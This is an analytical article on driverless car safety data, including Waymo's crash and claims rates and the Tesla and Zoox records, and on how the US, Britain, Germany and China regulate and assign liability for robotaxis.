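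Insurance claims offer another way to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Liability claims leave out many crashes in which the other driver was clearly to blame, so they come closer to measuring the harm the cars caused. Waymo's involvement is a reason for some caution, but claims would be difficult to hide because the people who suffered the damage usually file them.

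According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mainly because it had more cars on the road. Its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. Some of that drop may have occurred because federal regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025. The 2026 rate does not mean Waymo is worse than human drivers, who have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Of Waymo's 186 crashes in the county this year, more than 80 percent caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

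### Is the comparison fair?

An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless cars in crashes were empty. In a smaller set of more serious crashes, someone was injured 14 percent of the time when the driverless car was empty, 44 percent when it was occupied, and 66 percent when a human was driving. Occupancy explains about 42 percent of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

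Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82 percent. As a rough estimate from Jang's figures, injury crashes might have been about 1.6 times as common if every driverless car had been occupied. Waymo would then have had around 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72 percent fewer than human drivers.

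Rates per mile also don't account for any extra driving. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles to replace one mile in a private car, an 82 percent reduction per mile becomes a 64 percent reduction per trip.

The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure how its cars change the safety of existing traffic, and because nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. If impaired drivers caused half of all serious crashes while driving almost none of the miles, excluding them would lower the benchmark from 58 crashes to 29, and Waymo's three would still be 90 percent fewer. Swiss Re found that Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims even when compared with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment.

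Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, says in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving vehicles should "be held to a higher standard". Waymo would meet a considerably higher standard on injury crashes than the average driver does.

The comparison is limited more by where and when the cars drove. The five areas have little snow, and Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. The totals combine many versions of the software, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to notice. The comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyze separately, so its 82 and 95 percent reductions don't apply to freeways, which California is concerned about.

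### Deaths

By August 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had been involved in three fatal collisions. In January 2025, one person died in San Francisco in a crash involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into a Waymo and was thrown into the road. Westword reports that human drivers struck both Waymos from behind, one in standing traffic and the other as it slowed to turn into a parking lot.

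The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Police quoted in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* said a human driver hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo. The Los Angeles Times says Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three deaths.

Two of these deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over that distance. With only two deaths, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 92 percent below the national rate to 2.4 times that rate. The national rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts a death only once even if several vehicles were involved. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

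Driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so they probably have fewer fatal ones too, since speeding, drink-driving and distraction contribute to both. But the lower rate of serious crashes doesn't rule out a rare fault that kills people without first causing many injuries.

### Tesla, Zoox and the rest

Operators must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far they drive. IIHS says Waymo is the only one that volunteers its driverless mileage.

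| Service | Reported crashes | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 183 with injuries, through June 2026 | 271.3 million |
| Tesla in Austin, with safety monitors | 14, June 2025 to January 2026 | About 800,000 (estimate) |
| Tesla Cybercab | 8 in its first two months | No separate figure |
| Zoox | 18 in California in 2026, by early October | Not published |
| Cruise (closed) | 50 police-reportable, 2021 to 2024 | Not available to IIHS |

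The count of 14 Tesla crashes comes from CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Using estimated mileage, the news site Electrek calculated that Tesla's cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, compared with once every 98,000 for Waymo, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. Tesla had safety monitors in its cars and Waymo didn't, so the gap between the companies' software could be larger than those figures suggest. But Waymo's average covers years in which the reporting rules were different.

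Comparisons between Tesla and human drivers have been less careful. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* compares an earlier count of nine Tesla crashes with a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. But that rate counts crashes, and counting crashed vehicles instead gives one every 300,000 miles. Tesla's count also includes minor contacts. If 22 percent of its later total of 14 crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had about three such crashes in 800,000 miles, or 3.8 per million. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 11 per million, so these data don't show whether the cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

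Tesla also had NHTSA withhold its descriptions of the crashes for months. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the descriptions, once public, showed remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, the operator drove the car over a curb and into a metal fence. Dagens reports that Tesla first filed a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then changed it in December to a minor injury with hospitalization.

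In July 2026, Tesla said its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" isn't a category in the federal reports. Even if it meant that nobody was hurt, the record would be weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, who at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin would have had about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and a 29 percent chance of having none. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives the more recent count for the Cybercab, but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

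One company's crash record is not a reliable guide to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though the two companies had driven fewer than two million driverless miles combined.

Jang's method works without the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes the cars have. Among driverless cars from all operators, the share of crashes that involved turning across oncoming traffic was less than half the share among human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The ratio was similar when Waymo's cars were excluded, but that sample was small. A fleet could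 also have a good ratio while crashing often, for example if its cars braked so abruptly that other drivers kept hitting them.

These studies all use American crash reports, so they don't cover Chinese services. A comparable study of those services would need crash reports and fully driverless mileage from the same roads, but Baidu's published mileage total includes driving that was not fully driverless.

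### Few crashes, repeated violations

In November 2026, California called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard, while the company was reporting 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Potter compares the two claims. Both can be true, partly because the crash figures leave out freeways.

Most violations don't end in a crash. Suppose one in every 1,000 illegal passes of a stopped school bus injures a child. A fleet that makes 50 such passes has a 5 percent chance of injuring anyone, so its crash record will probably show no injuries. If the fleet grows and makes 1,000 passes, the chance rises to 63 percent. Regulators who wait for crash data will learn about the danger after a child has been hurt.

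A large fleet's average can also hide a serious fault. If a software error had doubled Waymo's serious crashes from three to six, its cars would still have had 90 percent fewer than human drivers, instead of 95 percent fewer. Waymo's cars avoid so many ordinary crashes, especially at intersections, that they could be dangerous around school buses and still have an excellent overall record.

The crash rate omits some kinds of harm. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers don't count such vehicles either. The rule is the same for both, but it favors robotaxis if they stop in traffic more often than people do. In 2025, drivers swerved around the Waymo stopped on US 101, and two of them collided. That crash would not have counted even if it had happened on a surface street. The rate also excludes delays that stalled robotaxis cause to ambulances.

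Violation counts can give the same weight to driving 1 mph over the limit as to driving past a stopped school bus. They also leave out driving that is legal but too fast for the conditions, which may have happened in Santa Monica.

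## Who answers for a car without a driver?

In late September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and found nobody at the wheel. The department said its citation books had no option for a robot, and state law let officers ticket only a driver or operator for a moving violation, according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025).

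Parking tickets had never been a problem, because an officer can leave one on an empty car and the city can bill the owner. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to city figures reported in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $1,700 a day. Waymo now has more than 1,200 cars in the city, so this is a small operating cost. *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* (Dnistran) reports that Waymo also pays its parking fines in Austin but contests tickets it considers mistaken.

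### California's notices

Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company behind a driverless car. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who stops the car leaves the notice where its registration papers are kept, and may first tell the car's remote operator that it is coming. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends the notice to the company's address.

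The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's driving endangered someone. The DMV can then ask for video and for records of the car's speed, braking and steering. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the notice goes to the manufacturer because only the manufacturer can correct the behavior.

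A notice carries no fixed penalty. A human driver pays fines for tickets and loses their license after enough of them, but the California Assembly Transportation Committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, quotes the DMV as saying it may restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company can't fix the problem.

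This could be more effective than a fine, because an illegal U-turn by a Waymo, unlike one by a human driver, may reveal a fault in thousands of cars. But police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department depends on the company to report its own violation. A company that fails to do so risks its permit, but only if the DMV finds out. It isn't clear how many notices police have issued so far.

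### Emergency orders and targeted restrictions

The April 2026 rules also cover emergencies. A company must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and order its cars out of a closed area within two minutes of an official's electronic message. It must also update its plan for working with emergency crews every year and give those crews access to manual controls that override the software, according to the California DMV.

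The rules also let the DMV restrict part of a service. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections, the DMV was reluctant to shut the company down and persuaded it to halve its fleet. Now the DMV can order such a cut. It can also limit where, when, how fast or in what weather the cars may drive, or require a person on board.

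The DMV used this power in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on city streets. A regulator will probably act sooner if it doesn't have to shut down the whole service. But a targeted restriction works only if the danger is confined to what it covers, and city streets have construction zones too.

### Texas gives the car an operator

Since 2017, section 545.453 of the Texas Transportation Code has made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law while the system is engaged. This applies whether or not the owner is in the car. The system itself counts as licensed to drive.

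This settles who gets the ticket, but a ticket designed for one person has little effect on a large company. In Texas, the maximum fine for a first conviction for passing a stopped school bus is $1,250. Paying that for each of the two dozen citations from Austin's school district would have cost Waymo $30,000. A legislature could raise fines for companies, but the threat of losing permission to operate is much stronger. Under a 2025 Texas law, companies have needed state authorization to run driverless commercial services since May 2026, and the state can suspend that authorization if the cars endanger the public. To get it, a company mainly has to state that its cars meet the legal requirements.

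### Federal and state powers

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, while states license drivers, register cars and enforce traffic law. A driverless car blurs this division because the vehicle is also the driver. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy that keeps the division as it is. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) notes that, according to the strategy, a violation of state traffic law can therefore also be evidence of a federal safety defect. Waymo's school bus violations led to both local citations and a federal recall.

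Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not a computer's ability to drive. NHTSA therefore oversees automated driving mostly through its authority over defects, which relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls.

Crash reports are useful only if companies write them honestly. After the October 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise sent NHTSA a report that didn't mention that its car had dragged a woman. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

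A recall also brings years of paperwork. In its letter about Waymo's construction zone recall, NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. These reports track how many cars have been fixed, which made sense when owners had to bring them to a dealer. But Waymo updated its whole fleet in two weeks. Regulators now need to know whether the new software works, and counting updated cars doesn't show that.

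NHTSA can also apply pressure without opening a case. On July 8, 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that their cars were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. He called this "a functional insufficiency" and gave the companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix it. But as Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) points out, a human driver can be fined or jailed for blocking an ambulance, and it isn't clear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same thing.

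### What Congress and NHTSA are working on

Congress has not passed a national law on self-driving cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would stop states from prohibiting driverless passenger cars, but a House committee left it out of the highway bill it approved in May, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. For driverless trucks, the highway bill would require a safety case from the manufacturer and let a federal agency override stricter state rules.

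That bill never reached a vote of the full House. The current highway law expires on December 11, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend it and leave the rest to the new Congress in January. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the House committee, doesn't want to start from scratch. Campaigners want him to drop the bill, partly because they think it would speed up the release of untested vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

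NHTSA has begun work on a standard for how well self-driving systems drive. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule that would identify the driving skills a system needs and test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The agency was due to publish a first request for comments in October 2026 but apparently hasn't. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a November 19 overview of the agency's latest actions, doesn't mention one. Even after that request, NHTSA would have to propose a rule and take comments again before any standard became binding, so a federal driving test is probably years away.

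In July, NHTSA also announced a $5 million, three-year consortium with an SAE affiliate to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that an industry consortium can't substitute for binding rules.

The agency has moved faster to remove requirements that assume a human driver. In June it proposed no longer requiring a brake pedal in cars without manual controls, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In October it proposed dropping the requirement for manual turn signal controls in the same cars and setting a standard for optional cyan lamps that show when a computer is driving. Such lamps would have shown the San Bruno officers that the car they were stopping was driving itself. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that one member of the public objected to the lamps,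 saying that people who recognize a robotaxi may cut in front of it because they expect it to brake.

### Approval before deployment

Several other countries require the government to approve a self-driving car before it carries the public.

| Place | Approval needed | Who answers for the driving | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | State permits for testing, then for service | The manufacturer, through notices | Notices since July 2026 |
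| Texas | State authorization, mainly on the company's own statements | The owner of the driving system | Authorization since May 2026 |
| Great Britain | Government authorization of the vehicle | The authorized company, and a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Germany | Federal permit for the vehicle, local approval of the area | The vehicle's keeper and its technical supervisor | In force since 2021 |
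| Shenzhen, China | City permission | The vehicle's owner or manager | In force since 2022 |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest law on who answers for the car. Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. The government can fine that company, order it to fix a problem, or withdraw the authorization. Managers can be prosecuted if the company hides safety information or gives false information. A person in the car who is able to take over is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but must still make sure the car is insured and take over when properly asked.

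Under the Act, ministers must write safety principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, but it doesn't settle how fast a careful driver would go past a school, the question raised by Waymo's crash in Santa Monica. Most of the scheme isn't in force yet, but the government planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 under separate permits.

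Germany's 2021 law requires each driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch the system off or approve a maneuver. If the car is stuck, for example behind a broken-down van, and can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then suggests a maneuver, such as crossing the solid line, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The car must not carry out a maneuver that would endanger someone, even if the supervisor orders it. A designated person therefore decides whether to make an exception, as London's police had also wanted, although they wanted that person inside the car. However, a citywide emergency could overwhelm the supervisors, as it did Waymo's staff in San Francisco.

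The German law also makes one of the Ethics Commission's principles binding. If a crash will endanger human lives whatever the car does, its software may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

The United Nations has regulated Level 3 lane keeping since 2021 and has been preparing a much broader regulation for automated driving systems. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026. It has two versions because some countries approve vehicles in advance, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Both versions call for developers to have a safety management system, make a safety case, and monitor their cars after release. In September, Fischer still listed shaping the version for self-certifying countries among NHTSA's current tasks. UN rules alone don't allow cars on the road, because each country has to apply them and still controls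 its own traffic law.

In China, national ministries started a pilot program in November 2023 in which they approve vehicle models and cities supervise their use on the road. Cities also have their own rules. In Shenzhen, police deal with the owner or manager of a fully driverless car that breaks a traffic law. The owner or manager also pays for crashes that are the car's fault, and can then seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Because services need prior approval, the Chinese authorities can quickly stop growth across the country, as they did when they froze new permits in 2026. But the Wuhan failure that led to the freeze happened in a service they had already approved.

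### Who pays after a crash?

People who are hurt get compensation through civil liability, not through fines or permits. In the 2023 Cruise crash, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car and fled, and the Cruise car then dragged her. Both the driver and Cruise could be to blame.

The woman could have sued Cruise for negligence. She would have had to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured her. Her lawyer might have argued that a careful company would have tested what its cars do when a person is underneath. Cruise could have replied that nobody could be expected to foresee such an unusual sequence of events. The two sides would then have argued about what the engineers knew and did.

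In a product liability case, the company can be liable for a defective design even if its engineers were careful. In California, a plaintiff can show a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The second test usually involves comparing the design with a safer alternative. Here the alternative is easy to describe, because Cruise's recall made its cars stay still after such collisions. California's courts allow plaintiffs to use a later repair as evidence in a strict liability case, though not to prove negligence.

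Product cases are expensive because experts have to study logs and software. An end-to-end network makes this worse because there may be no faulty line of code to find. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a simpler approach, in which the law treats the computer as a driver with a duty of care and makes the manufacturer pay when the computer breaks that duty. The woman would then only have to show that a careful human driver wouldn't have moved the car. This seems fairer for ordinary crashes, because a victim shouldn't need a software expert to prove that a car ran a red light.

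A jury would also have had to divide responsibility between Cruise and the driver who fled. Suppose it set the woman's medical bills and lost income at $6 million and her suffering at $4 million, and held Cruise 40 percent responsible. Under California law, each defendant can be made to pay all of the economic loss but only its own share of the rest. If the other driver couldn't pay, Cruise would owe $6 million plus 40 percent of $4 million, or $7.6 million. Cruise instead settled in 2024, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

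Meeting federal standards would not have protected Cruise from such a suit, since federal law preserves ordinary claims for damages. Victims in Britain can get compensation more easily, because under a 2018 law the insurer of a self-driving car pays first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the car's keeper pays without proof of fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in a crash caused by an autonomous driving function.

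### When a person was supposed to supervise

Responsibility can shift to a person who had a duty to watch the road. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of probation. She took the criminal blame, although the NTSB had also faulted the software's design.

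Civil courts can divide the blame. In August 2025, a jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove through an intersection, killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

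The same software can therefore cost its maker very different amounts depending on whether the person inside has to supervise it. If so, the manufacturer can argue that the person should have stepped in. Otherwise, only the company, other road users and perhaps the remote staff can share the blame. This gives a company a financial reason to keep a feature at Level 2 even when it does nearly all the driving. If the Miami verdict survives the appeal, it will weaken that incentive.

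### Self-certification or prior approval?

The best argument for letting companies certify their own cars is that they can fix faults quickly. Waymo updated every car within three weeks of deciding to correct its school bus fault. If a regulator had taken three months to approve the fix, cars with the old software would have kept encountering school buses during that time, unless someone had taken them off the road. Supporters add that delaying a car that is safer than human drivers leads to avoidable deaths, and that regulators don't yet know how to test driving software well enough to justify the wait.

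The same case can also support prior approval. The fault came from a routine software release, and an outside test might have caught it before any child was at risk, if the test had included a stopped school bus. Children at a bus stop gain nothing from an early release and never agreed to the risk. Prior approval doesn't have to involve checking every line of every update. Under a UN regulation on software updates, authorities already approve a manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the manufacturer needs fresh approval only for changes that affect what the authorities approved.

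Self-certification is also weaker for driving than for brakes, because there is no published standard for driving that a company could certify it meets. Brakes have to meet one, and NHTSA can buy the car and test them. Even for equipment, checking afterwards can leave a car on the road while its legality is in doubt. Tesla began carrying passengers in its Cybercab without the federal exemption that Zoox had obtained for a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an investigation. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) attributes the investigation to Tesla's refusal to take part in the exemption process. By late October the Cybercab had been carrying passengers for weeks, and according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, the investigation was still open.

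The most important difference is that NHTSA must prove that a defect poses an unreasonable risk before it can force a recall, while a permit puts the burden of proof on the company. California barred Waymo from freeways five days after the second November incident, and Waymo now has to convince the DMV that its cars are safe there. By contrast, NHTSA opened its inquiry into whether the school bus remedy worked almost a year after Waymo had installed it.

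A permit can still be a weak test of safety. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for an ordinary car. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a driver would have an 83 percent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, and a car with twice that crash rate would have a 69 percent chance. The mileage is therefore very weak evidence of safety, so regulators have to rely almost entirely on the safety case that California also requires, and DMV staff have to be able to judge it. A fixed driving test can also be weak, because developers can tune their software to pass it. An examiner could vary the scenes without warning, but the test would then lose some of the repeatability NHTSA wants.

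On this evidence, the United States would gain more from a federal standard for driving than from making NHTSA approve every car in advance. Companies could certify that their cars meet the standard, and regulators would have a clearer basis for a recall. Until it exists, only states can require a company, through permits, to show that its cars can drive before they carry passengers, and many require little.
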